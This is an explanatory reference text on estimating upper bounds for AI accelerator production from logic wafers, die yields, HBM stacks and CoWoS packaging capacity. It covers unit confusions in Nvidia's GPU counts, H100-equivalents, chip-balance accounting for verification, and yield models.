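# Bounding AI accelerator production from wafers, yields, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging

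## How AI accelerators are made and what a production bound is

An AI accelerator is a processor built mainly for training AI models or for inference, which means running finished models. Nvidia sells the most, and AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei also design their own. These companies rarely publish how many they make, so outsiders estimate it. One way is to calculate the most accelerators that could have been made from a known supply of silicon, memory and packaging work. This maximum is called a production bound. The calculation is possible because each accelerator of a given design uses a roughly known amount of each input, and a handful of firms supply most of all three.

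Nvidia owns no chip factories. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung as makers of its wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as suppliers of its memory. Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet are among the contractors that assemble and test its final products. The H100, which Nvidia began shipping in late 2022, goes through most of these stages.

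### One H100, from wafer to server

Production begins with a wafer start, when a blank silicon disc 300 mm across enters a fabrication plant. The H100's wafers are processed at TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan, Taiwan, according to *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), an article from the semiconductor analysis firm SemiAnalysis. Machines build up transistors and wiring layer by layer, repeating the same rectangle of circuitry, called a die, across the disc. The H100's compute die measures 814 mm², close to the reticle limit of about 858 mm² (26 by 33 mm), the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

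Next, in wafer test, a tester probes each die while it is still part of the wafer. The share of dies that work is the die yield. A die with faults can still pass. The full H100 design has 144 processing units, but the server version runs on 132 of them, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator*. Nvidia can therefore switch off a few bad units and still sell the die, a practice called harvesting. After the test, a saw cuts the wafer into separate dies, a step called dicing.

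Wafers sometimes wait partway through production. In mid-2023, demand for phone and PC chips was weak, and TSMC was using less than 70% of its capacity on the process family that includes the one used for the H100. Nvidia ordered H100 wafers well before anyone could package them, and TSMC kept them almost finished in a "die bank", Patel and colleagues reported. Such wafers are work in progress because they have entered production but cannot yet be used as accelerators.

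The memory comes from other companies. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies on top of a base die that controls them. The H100 has room for six stacks around its compute die. The common version has five 16 GB stacks, for 80 GB in total, and a piece of dummy silicon in the sixth place for structural support. SK Hynix had over 95% of the market for this generation of HBM in 2023.

TSMC joins compute die and memory by a process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS. The H100 uses CoWoS-S, the variant with a silicon interposer, a layer that carries the wiring between the dies. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Expansion*, describe the steps:

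1. TSMC makes the interposers on a silicon wafer of their own. They contain wiring and vertical connections but no transistors.
2. Machines place tested compute dies and HBM stacks on the interposer wafer, and an oven melts the solder that holds them.
3. Resin fills the gaps and encases the dies. Grinding then thins the wafer to about 100 micrometres, which exposes the vertical connections on its underside.
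4. A saw cuts the interposer wafer into units, and a machine mounts each unit on a package substrate, the base that connects it to a circuit board.

A "CoWoS wafer" is different from the logic wafer that held the compute dies, and analysts count the two separately. Steps 2 and 3 make up the chip-on-wafer stage, and step 4 is the wafer-on-substrate stage. TSMC has long licensed the wafer-on-substrate stage to outside assembly and test firms, chiefly ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor. It has now decided to outsource much more of the chip-on-wafer stage as well, according to press reports summarised in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026).

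The finished component is a package, which still has to pass final testing. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that King Yuan Electronics (KYEC), a Taiwanese testing company, does final testing and burn-in for TSMC and Nvidia. Burn-in means running the part hot and at raised voltage so that weak units fail early, as TVBS explains in a profile of KYEC. SPIL offers the same services, and ASE's *SPIL hosts NVIDIA founder and CEO Jensen Huang at new factory site* (2025) describes an entire SPIL plant designed around Nvidia's demand. The packaging yield is the share of packages that survive assembly and testing. A failure at this stage is expensive because a good compute die and five good memory stacks are usually discarded with the package.

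Contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron then build the packages into servers, typically with eight H100s in each. Server assembly can delay accelerators but doesn't add to their number, so this reference counts packages that have passed final test.

### The scarcest input sets the limit

An H100 needs one working compute die, five HBM stacks and one place on an interposer wafer. Spare dies cannot make up for missing memory. Output in any period therefore cannot exceed what the scarcest input allows:

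N ≤ the smallest, over all inputs i, of (Sᵢ × yᵢ ÷ aᵢ)

N is the number of finished packages. Sᵢ is the supply of input i available for accelerators, including stock left over from earlier periods. yᵢ is the share of that input that ends up in a working package, and aᵢ is the amount one package needs.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI hardware, uses formulas of this kind to get from a number of chips to the inputs they consumed. Turned round, they give one ceiling per input:

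- Logic: logic wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ compute dies per package
- CoWoS: CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield
- HBM: stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per package

Here is a quarter's H100 production with invented round numbers. Die yield is 70% and packaging yield 95%.

| Input | Supply in the quarter | Conversion | Ceiling (packages) |
|---|---|---|---|
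| Logic wafers | 10,000 | × 60 × 0.70 × 0.95 | 399,000 |
| CoWoS wafers | 12,000 | × 30 × 0.95 | 342,000 |
| HBM stacks | 1,600,000 | × 0.95 ÷ 5 | 304,000 |

Memory is the tightest constraint, so the production bound is 304,000 accelerators. Doubling the logic wafers would only enlarge the die bank. Another 400,000 HBM stacks, a quarter more, would raise the memory limit to 380,000, but output could rise only to 342,000 because of the limit on CoWoS capacity.

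The hard part of the formula is the phrase "available to accelerators". Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. (Its longer methodology gives slightly lower figures, with logic at about 10%.) Phone and PC chips took most of the remaining logic wafers. If an analyst assumed that every advanced logic wafer could have become accelerators, the resulting ceiling would be eight to ten times what the four companies used, which is valid but too loose to be of much use. CoWoS and HBM give much tighter bounds because they have few other customers.

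The input that limits production changes over time. CoWoS was the tightest in 2023 and again around the turn of 2025, but by the last quarter of 2025 the four designers were taking 97% of HBM supply and 84% of CoWoS, according to Epoch AI's figures. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive was still describing CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" in July 2026. Two months later, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of TSMC's most advanced logic capacity too. Smaller parts can also run short. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its accelerators, has named optical components and circuit boards as constraints, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*.

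An upper bound that leaves out an input such as circuit boards is looser than it could be but still holds, whereas real output can exceed a bound that leaves out a supplier. TrendForce relays a report that ASE and SPIL are building their own chip-on-wafer lines, so that chip designers could send them finished TSMC wafers for the whole CoWoS process. A bound based only on TSMC's packaging lines would miss every accelerator made that way.

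### Capacity, throughput, estimate and bound

Published figures for "production" can refer to four different quantities.

Installed capacity is what a line could process if it ran full, usually measured in wafers per month. It can be well below what a plant's cleanroom has space for. When TSMC opened a packaging plant in Zhunan in 2023, Patel and colleagues estimated that the cleanroom had space for perhaps a million wafers a year, but most of the equipment had not yet been installed. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, and most circulating figures are year-end snapshots: 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. If capacity grew steadily through 2025, the year's total was about 645,000 wafers, rather than the 840,000 obtained by multiplying the midpoint of the later range by twelve.

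Actual throughput is the amount the line processed. Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers used 98 to 99% of CoWoS capacity in the winter of 2024–25 and 83 to 86% in the later quarters of 2025. It cautions that the remainder includes use by companies outside the dataset and estimation error, as well as any idle capacity.

A best estimate is the analyst's central guess, and the true value can be higher or lower. In June 2023, TrendForce expected TSMC to reach 12,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of that year, in a release carried by TechPowerUp (2023). Epoch AI now uses 13,000 to 16,000 for the same date. By Epoch AI's figures, TrendForce's forecast was reasonable but too low to serve as an upper bound.

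An upper bound is a number that output cannot exceed if the stated assumptions hold. To calculate one, the analyst uses the highest defensible values for supply and yield and the lowest for the amount each package needs. In the example above, raising packaging yield to 100% increases the memory ceiling from 304,000 to 320,000. Using central guesses in the minimum rule gives only a central guess at the ceiling. For example, in a meaningful share of Epoch AI's simulation runs for the first quarter of 2025, the four designers used more CoWoS capacity than the central supply estimate.

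### Counting forwards from inputs or backwards from sales

The calculation described so far is the forward method, from inputs to units. Most published counts use the revenue method instead:

units sold = revenue from a product ÷ its average price

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip count by splitting the computing revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter among products, with the help of remarks on earnings calls, and dividing each part by an estimated price. The result depends heavily on that price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the H100 and its successor the H200, excluding special versions for China, which is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000. Nvidia's chief executive has put the number at 4 million. When Epoch AI later fixed a bug that had lowered its count, the corrected figure was above Nvidia's, so it raised its price assumptions slightly.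 That is sensible calibration, but it means that agreement with Nvidia's number is no longer an independent test of the model.

The revenue method also counts sales, and a company can make chips it does not sell. In April 2025, new US export restrictions left Nvidia with an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, a reduced version of the H100 for the Chinese market. These chips had used wafers, memory and packaging but brought in no revenue. Dividing revenue by the lowest plausible price therefore gives a ceiling on sales, but not on production. Epoch AI's figures for input use include such unsold chips, but they start from its sales counts, so they are not a separate forward count. They can still be used to check whether a sales count would have needed more CoWoS or HBM than existed.

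Organizations make these estimates for different purposes. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI says it aims to understand AI progress and its effects on society, and its *AI chip components documentation* adds bottlenecks and export policy to that aim. SemiAnalysis sells supply-chain research to subscribers; one of its 2023 articles sorted equipment makers by how much they stood to gain from the CoWoS expansion. TrendForce, a market research firm, forecasts capacity and demand for the industry. Investment banks such as JP Morgan estimate wafer use for investors. JP Morgan put Nvidia's CoWoS use in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, close to Epoch AI's 187,000, but the bank does not publish its method, so outsiders cannot tell how much the two methods have in common.

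### The chip balance

A government or an international body might want to know how many accelerators exist, and where. The natural tool is a chip balance, an account for a country over a period:

closing stock = opening stock + **production** + imports − exports − retirements

Imports and exports cancel out worldwide, so only production adds to the total number of chips. Proposals such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have monitors watch HBM production, logic fabrication and packaging. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that monitoring is feasible because the industry is so concentrated.

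The equation cannot check the production figure by itself. Suppose a country declares an opening stock of 500,000 accelerators, production of 200,000, imports of 50,000, exports of 120,000 and retirements of 30,000. Inspectors visit the declared sites and count 600,000, as the equation requires. If the country also made 60,000 accelerators in secret and hid them, the equation would still balance, because those chips are missing from both the declarations and the count. A bound calculated from inputs does not depend on the declared figures. If the wafers, memory and packaging available could have yielded at most 210,000 packages, the country can have hidden no more than 10,000 from that period's production. If they could have yielded 260,000, the bound would not rule out the 60,000 hidden accelerators.

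## Choosing the unit: dies, packages, modules or "GPUs"

A production bound and a declared figure are comparable only if both count the same objects, and chip companies don't use a single unit. Nvidia calls its accelerators "GPUs" (graphics processing units), which can mean either dies or packages. Choosing one or the other can double or halve a count.

In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Washington that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Hopper, the previous generation, which includes the H100 and H200, had reached 4 million over its lifetime. Both figures exclude China, according to the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October*. Huang was counting each compute die as a GPU, and a Blackwell package has two while a Hopper package has one. Nvidia had therefore shipped about 3 million Blackwell packages, 25% fewer than the 4 million Hopper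 packages, even though its GPU count was 50% higher.

Huang's spoken words don't quite settle this. He mentioned 6 million "of the Blackwells" and then added that each Blackwell has two GPUs "in one large package", which a listener could take to mean 6 million packages. Epoch AI found the answer in small print on the slide: "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip". (Rubin is the generation after Blackwell.)

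Nvidia's revenue also fits 3 million packages better than 6 million. The lowest price Epoch AI assumes for a Blackwell package in a rack system is $33,000, so 3 million packages would have brought in at least $99 billion and 6 million at least $198 billion. Nvidia's revenue from all data-centre computing was $111 billion between February and October 2025, and Blackwell had earned about $11 billion in the quarter before that.

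Most press coverage left out the small print. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) reported the 6 million as "units", and Sun (2025), in *Nvidia First Presents Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip*, compared 6 million Blackwells directly with 4 million Hoppers. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) made the same comparison and misstated the 4 million Hoppers as 4 billion. All three repeated Huang's forecast of 20 million Blackwells and early Rubins by the end of 2026. At two GPUs per package, that is 10 million packages, or two and a half times Hopper's total instead of five times.

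The same thing had happened in March 2025, when a slide from Nvidia (2025) compared 1.3 million Hoppers for the four largest US cloud companies in 2024 with 3.6 million Blackwells "so far" in 2025. A note in brackets read "2-GPUs per Chip", so the second figure meant 1.8 million packages. In packages, the growth was 1.4-fold, not 2.8-fold. The Reuters article *Nvidia CEO says orders for 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs exclude Meta* (Cherney, Bajwa and Kachwala) left out the note, but it did report that the figure counted orders, not deliveries, and excluded Meta, smaller cloud companies and startups.

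Elsewhere in the same slides, Nvidia described a server rack with "72 Blackwell GPUs", this time counting packages. Dividing 3.6 million by 72 gives 50,000 racks, but the orders would fill only 25,000.

### Racks named by die, then by package again

Nvidia sells most Blackwells in that rack, the NVL72, named after the NVLink connection that lets its 72 packages work together. In the March 2025 speech transcribed in *NVIDIA at GTC 2025*, Huang said that calling the two-die Blackwell chip one GPU "was wrong". He said every die would count as a GPU from Rubin onwards, but he would not rename Blackwell. The first Rubin rack was therefore named the NVL144, although it also had 72 packages. In October 2025, Huang nevertheless counted Blackwells by the die.

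Nvidia then changed the names. A January 2026 press release (Nvidia, 2026) used the name Vera Rubin NVL72 (Vera is the accompanying central processor). The number again refers to packages, as CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* explains. By March 2026 the old labels had returned with new meanings, on a roadmap set out in *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026). The table covers that roadmap and the 2025 one. Nvidia's 2025 plan gave Rubin Ultra, a larger version of Rubin, four compute dies per package.

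| Name | Roadmap | The number counts | Packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell NVL72 | 2025 | packages | 72 |
| Rubin NVL144 | 2025 | dies | 72 |
| Rubin NVL72 | 2026 | packages | 72 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 2025 | dies | 144 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 | 2026 | packages | 144 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 2026 | packages | 576, across eight racks |

An "NVL576" in a document from 2025 is a quarter the size of one in a document from 2026. The new sense of NVL144 was in ordinary use by July, when *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) described rumoured delays to those racks. Nvidia now counts packages in its rack names. It is less clear which unit Huang will use when he next gives a total, and Rubin is now a large business. In November, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Rubin brought in $20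 billion in its first quarter on sale.

### What one package contains

The next table gives the number of compute dies and HBM stacks per package for several common accelerators. The last two columns show how many packages a million dies or a million stacks would supply, ignoring production losses.

| Accelerator | Compute dies | HBM stacks | Packages per million dies | Packages per million stacks |
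|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 5 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2 | 8 | 500,000 | 125,000 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2 | 8 | 500,000 | 125,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2 | 8 | 500,000 | 125,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2 | 8 | 500,000 | 125,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2 | 4 | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| AMD MI300X and MI355X | 8 | 8 | 125,000 | 125,000 |

The Blackwell figures agree with a film Huang showed in Washington, in which TSMC places 32 Blackwell dies and 128 HBM stacks on one interposer wafer. Both counts work out to 16 packages per wafer.

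A die is a poor unit for comparing companies. AMD's compute dies are far smaller than Nvidia's, so eight of them are far from equivalent to eight H100s. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, joked that under Huang's rule AMD could advertise its eight-package server as a 64-GPU system. They also point out that a Rubin package has two further dies for input and output. Counting every logic die in the package would give four, but only two do the computing.

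Halving the number of dies doesn't always give the number of packages either. In March 2025 Nvidia was planning a version of the B300 with one die per package, according to Patel and colleagues. A server would hold 16 of these packages, mounted in pairs on eight modules. For that product, the number of packages equals the number of dies, and the number of modules is half that.

### Modules and superchips

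A module is a board or carrier that holds one or more packages. Nvidia's GB200 superchip, for example, has one Grace central processor and two B200 packages. The central processor doesn't count as an accelerator, so one superchip contains two accelerators, with four compute dies and 16 HBM stacks between them. A full NVL72 rack holds 36 superchips, 72 packages, 144 compute dies and 576 HBM stacks, which Nvidia's slide lists as "576 memory chips".

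Module designs change more often than the packages on them. *GTC 2025 recap* (Lockwood, 2025) describes the next board, for the GB300, which carries two central processors and four B300 packages. Its packages sit in sockets, whereas the GB200's are soldered down. A technician can therefore replace one bad GB300 package and keep the rest of the board, so the number of packages used can rise while the number of boards stays the same.

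Companies do announce purchases in modules. In a January 2026 release, Nvidia said Microsoft's new data centres would grow to "hundreds of thousands" of Vera Rubin superchips. Each superchip has two Rubin packages, so 300,000 of them would contain 600,000 accelerators, or 1.2 million "GPUs" if Huang were counting dies.

### Which products the count includes

Two counts can differ widely even when they use the same unit. Data Center Dynamics (2024) reported that TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm, counted 3.76 million Nvidia data-centre GPUs shipped in 2023. Press reports put that year's H100 shipments at about 550,000. Counting dies instead of packages would not explain this gap, because an H100 has only one GPU die.

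TechInsights probably counted many products besides the H100. Data Center Dynamics did not list them, but Nvidia's revenue indicates roughly what they cost. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's data-centre computing revenue at $38.9 billion for the fiscal year from February 2023 to January 2024. Divided by 3.76 million units, that is about $10,300 each, a third of Epoch AI's average H100 price of roughly $30,700. If 550,000 of the units were H100s at that price, they brought in $16.9 billion. The other 3.2 million would then have averaged under $7,000, and even less if Nvidia sold more H100s than that. Even the A100, the H100's predecessor, cost $10,000 or more, so the total must include a large number of cheaper cards.

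Both counts could be right, but they are useful for different things. Some of Nvidia's cheaper data-centre cards, such as the L40, use ordinary graphics memory and need neither HBM nor CoWoS. An analyst who compared all 3.76 million units with a CoWoS bound might wrongly conclude that Nvidia had made more accelerators than was possible, because many of the units did not use CoWoS.

Smaller companies' totals have the same problem. Epoch AI calculates from Cambricon's annual report that the Chinese designer sold about 39,000 chips of all kinds in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that nearly 14,000 of them were small chips for cameras and other devices, which together brought in about half a percent of Cambricon's revenue.

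### H100-equivalents

A count of packages gives no idea of how much computing they can do. For that, analysts convert each model into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI uses this formula:

H100-equivalents = packages × (model's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ H100's)

"8-bit" is the precision of the numbers, and "dense" means that the chip performs every multiplication. Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Nvidia's slides list 0.36 exaflops (0.36 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) at 8-bit precision for a rack of 72 Blackwell B300 packages, or 5 petaflops per package. An H100 delivers just under 2 petaflops, so a Blackwell package equals about 2.5 H100s. Rubin, as planned in 2025, equals about 8.4.

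Huang's comparison now has a third answer. If every Blackwell package is worth 2.5, the 3 million packages are 7.5 million H100-equivalents against Hopper's 4 million:

| Unit | Hopper | Blackwell | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "GPUs" as Huang counted them | 4 million | 6 million | 1.5 |
| Packages | 4 million | 3 million | 0.75 |
| H100-equivalents | 4 million | 7.5 million | 1.9 |

The conversion will also come out twice as high as it should if it divides one chip's speed with "sparsity" by another's speed without it. Sparsity is a technique in which the chip skips half the multiplications. Nvidia's headline speeds usually assume it, though Patel and colleagues say no one uses it. It doubles the H100's 16-bit speed on paper from 989 to 1,979 teraflops.

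Even a correct conversion is only a rough measure of usefulness. The H200 is essentially an H100 with 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB, yet both count as one H100. A chip's speed in practice also differs from its peak speed on paper. Still, the measure prevents some bad comparisons. In March 2026 Meta said it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips, but Epoch AI thinks most were older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power.

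### Packages for the balance, H100-equivalents for a limit

A chip balance tracks physical objects, so it needs packages. Nobody can take the two dies out of a Blackwell package and use them separately, and the package keeps its identity when someone moves it to another board. Mixing units would produce false alarms. If a manufacturer declared 200,000 Blackwell "GPUs" by the die and inspectors found 100,000 packages, half the output would seem to have vanished. (Wafer-scale chips, each of which takes up most of a wafer, would need a separate line in the account.)

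Separate package counts for each model would expose errors that could cancel out if the whole balance were kept in H100-equivalents. Suppose 1,000 H100s have disappeared and a clerk has recorded 400 Blackwell packages too many. Each error is worth 1,000 H100-equivalents, so the total looks right.

A limit on computing power has the opposite problem, because a cap on packages doesn't limit the performance of each one. A country capped at 100,000 packages could replace its H100s with Rubins and end up with about 840,000 H100-equivalents without breaking the rule. A cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents would allow about 40,000 Blackwell packages or 150,000 Trainium2s. It is more practical to count packages by model first and convert the counts to computing power afterwards, because the counts remain usable if the parties later choose a different measure of performance.

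An analyst can restate any shipment figure as a number of packages of named models, ordered or shipped, over a stated period and to stated customers. If the unit is unclear, the analyst can multiply each reading by the lowest plausible price and discard any reading whose total exceeds the company's revenue. If two readings remain, an upper bound has to use the larger. For example, Huang's 6 million "GPUs" become 3 million Blackwell packages shipped by October 2025 to customers outside China.

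## From logic wafers to working dies

The 3 million Blackwell packages that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025 contained 6 million compute dies, all made on TSMC's 300 mm wafers. To bound accelerator production from wafer supply, an analyst needs to know how many dies fit on a wafer, how many of those are good enough to sell, and how many wafers were made. The first can be calculated from geometry, but outsiders have to estimate the other two because TSMC doesn't publish its current yields or its wafer output by process.

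### Dies per wafer

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², or 87 times the 814 mm² of an H100 die. Fewer than 87 dies fit, because those along the rim would hang over the edge. A common approximation subtracts them. Du, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, use it to estimate manufacturing costs:

dies per wafer ≈ π(D/2)² ÷ A − πD ÷ √(2A)

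D is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's. The second term estimates the number of dies lost around the rim by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die of area A. For the H100 this gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies per wafer.

The outermost strip of a wafer is unusable. Epoch AI excludes 3 mm around the edge, which reduces the usable diameter to 294 mm and the estimate to 60.5 dies per wafer, or 60 whole dies.

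The formula ignores the die's shape, and its result is not a maximum. If the H100 die is as wide as the reticle limit allows (26 mm), it must be about 31.3 mm long. A straight grid of such rectangles, centred on the wafer, fits 67 inside the 294 mm circle and 68 on the full wafer. An upper bound should therefore be based on the grid, because the formula would put the ceiling about 10% too low with the edge loss and 7% too low without it. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) puts 72 H100-sized dies on a wafer, more than either method gives. Cerebras makes wafer-sized chips that compete with Nvidia's.

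### How defects turn into yield

The defect density, D₀, is the average number of defects per square centimetre. At an illustrative 0.1 defects per cm², an H100 die of 8.14 cm² has 0.814 defects on average, so 60 dies have about 49 in total. The yield also depends on how those defects are spread across the dies. Of the 60, 11 would have no defects if each defect hit a different die, and 59 would if all 49 hit the same one. A yield model assumes where a real wafer falls between these extremes.

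The simplest is the Poisson model:

Y = e^(−A·D₀)

Y is the share of dies with no defect. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Yield Modeling* (2008), a manufacturing course lecture, lists the assumptions used to calculate it: defects are points, each defect causes a fault, and their positions are independent. Under these assumptions, Y is 44% for the H100 die.

IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* calls the Poisson model overly pessimistic because real defects cluster, for instance around particles from one machine or near the wafer's edge. Clustered defects are more likely to land on the same die, so the same number of defects ruins fewer dies.

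Murphy's model allows for this by letting the defect density vary. Some areas are cleaner than average and others are dirtier, with densities spread in a triangle from zero to twice the mean. Averaging the Poisson yield over that triangle gives the formula in EESemi's *Test Yield Models*:

Y = [(1 − e^(−A·D₀)) ÷ (A·D₀)]²

This comes to 47% for the H100 die.

The negative binomial model replaces the triangle with a gamma distribution, a family of curves whose spread the analyst can adjust:

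Y = (1 + A·D₀ ÷ α)^(−α)

The clustering parameter, α, is low when defects cluster strongly. As α rises, the calculated yield approaches the Poisson yield. With α = 3, the yield is 49%.

Engineers fit α to measured yields because it can't be derived from theory, and published values vary widely. MIT's lecture gives 1.5 to 2 as typical for memory chips and microprocessors, which would raise the H100 yield estimate to 51 or 52%. *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) cites a value of 10 for TSMC's 7 nm generation, which would lower it to 46%. Uncertainty about clustering therefore changes the estimate by about four working dies per wafer.

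A published defect density also depends on the yield model used to calculate it. If 49% of H100-sized dies work, the negative binomial model with α = 3 implies 0.1 defects per cm², but the Poisson model implies 0.088. Putting 0.088 into the negative binomial formula would give a yield of 53%, about four percentage points too high.

None of the three formulas covers every loss. Some dies work but run too slowly, and some process faults ruin whole regions of a wafer regardless of die size. MIT's lecture treats both separately from random defects. Leaving these losses out keeps an upper bound valid but makes a best estimate too high.

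### Selling dies with defects

Nvidia can sell some dies with defects, so its usable yield is higher than the 44 to 49% of dies that have none. Harvesting lets it sell the main server version of the H100 with 12 of the 144 processor blocks switched off. The H100 also uses only 50 of the die's 60 MB of cache and 10 of its 12 memory controllers (Nvidia, 2022). The version on a plug-in PCIe card has 114 active blocks. A die with 20 bad blocks therefore can't be used in the main version but could still go on a card, and both count as accelerators. A production bound should use the share of dies good enough for the least demanding version on sale.

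To add harvesting to the Poisson model, an analyst can count only the area where a defect would be fatal:

Y = e^(−(1 − t)·A·D₀)

Here t is the share of the die that tolerates defects. If we assume t is 60%, which is not a figure from Nvidia, the average number of fatal defects per die falls from 0.814 to 0.326, and the yield rises from 44% to 72%. With the unrounded 60.5 dies per wafer, this raises the number of saleable dies per wafer from about 27 to 44.

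| Model | Yield, no defects allowed | Dies per wafer | Yield, 60% of area tolerant | Dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 44% | 27 | 72% | 44 |
| Murphy | 47% | 28 | 73% | 44 |
| Negative binomial (α = 3) | 49% | 29 | 73% | 44 |

Once the calculation includes harvesting, the choice of yield model hardly affects the result. The share of die area that can tolerate defects has a much larger effect. If that share were 50%, the Poisson yield would be 67%, and if it were 80%, the yield would be 85%.

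Some evidence supports a figure in that range. Cerebras says that caches, memory controllers and on-chip wiring may take up as much as half of a die like the H100's, leaving the rest for processor blocks. It adds that designers can make those other parts fault-tolerant too, and the H100's inactive cache and controllers suggest that Nvidia did. Twelve spare blocks are also plenty for random defects, since on average fewer than one per die lands in the tolerant area. Cerebras points out that a dense cluster of defects could still exceed the spares.

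A more careful calculation would treat each block separately. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) applies the negative binomial formula to each core, then simulates many dies to find how many have enough working cores. Doing this for the H100 would require the area of every block and Nvidia's rules for disabling blocks, but the published specifications include neither.

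Epoch AI uses die yields of 50 to 85% for advanced processes, with larger dies at the lower end. An analyst who distrusts all such figures can assume a yield of 100%. The ceiling is then the full 67 dies of the grid layout, about 52% above the 44 estimated here. Not knowing the yield at all therefore raises the ceiling by less than a factor of two.

For packages with two compute dies, the analyst should halve the number of good dies rather than square the yield, because testing removes bad dies before packaging and any two good ones can be paired. A wafer with 44 good dies supplies 22 such packages, less a few per cent for packaging losses.

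### Published defect densities

The best public defect density figure for TSMC's 5 nm family, which includes the processes behind Hopper and Blackwell, is six years old. *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* (Cutress, 2020) puts it at 0.10 to 0.11 defects per cm², read from a chart TSMC showed at its technology symposium in August 2020. TSMC expected to get below 0.10 in the following quarter. Its 7 nm process had reached 0.09 three quarters after high-volume production began.

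In January 2025, Cerebras was still using the same defect density, "reportedly" 0.001 per mm² (0.1 per cm²). Defect densities usually fall as a process matures, so this is probably too high for recent Blackwell production. If the true figure were 0.05 per cm², the Poisson yield for an H100-sized die would be 67% without harvesting and 85% with it, which are safer numbers to use for an upper bound.

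Less defect data is available for 3 nm. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* describes an April 2025 chart that compares the 7, 5, 3 and 2 nm generations at the same stage of development. The chart shows defects falling steeply at 3 nm as production grew, but it gives defect levels only relative to the other generations.

Academic cost models fill the gap with assumptions. *CATCH* (2025), a tool for comparing chips built from several small dies, uses 0.005 defects per mm² (0.5 per cm²) for 3 nm in most of its studies, five times the 5 nm figure. At that density, only 2% of H100-sized dies would be free of defects, and only 20% would be saleable even if 60% of the die area could tolerate defects. For the 88 mm² dies that *CATCH* finds cheapest at 3 nm, the defect-free share would be 64%. An error in the defect density therefore matters far more for Nvidia's large dies than for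 AMD's small ones. Treating the 0.5 as a measurement would be a mistake, and using it in an upper bound would be worse, because an overestimated defect density makes the bound too low.

### Inferring wafer supply from TSMC's revenue

TSMC does publish how its wafer revenue divides among process generations. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, 3 nm brought in 28% of the total. Epoch AI converts this revenue into wafers with an assumed price:

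wafers = revenue from the process ÷ price per wafer

Epoch AI's central price estimate is $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer, with a range of $17,000 to $22,000, and $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer. At $20,000 each, TSMC's 3 nm revenue of $8.01 billion in that quarter comes to about 400,000 wafers. Samsung and Intel also have advanced processes, so Epoch AI divides by TSMC's estimated 90% share of world capacity to get a world total of 445,000.

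Epoch AI compares its TSMC figures with estimates from SemiAnalysis. The last column of the table below is the wafer price at which the two would agree.

| Quarter of 2025 | TSMC's 3 nm revenue | Wafers (Epoch AI) | Wafers (SemiAnalysis) | Epoch AI higher by | Price for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Second | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
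| Third | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Fourth | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

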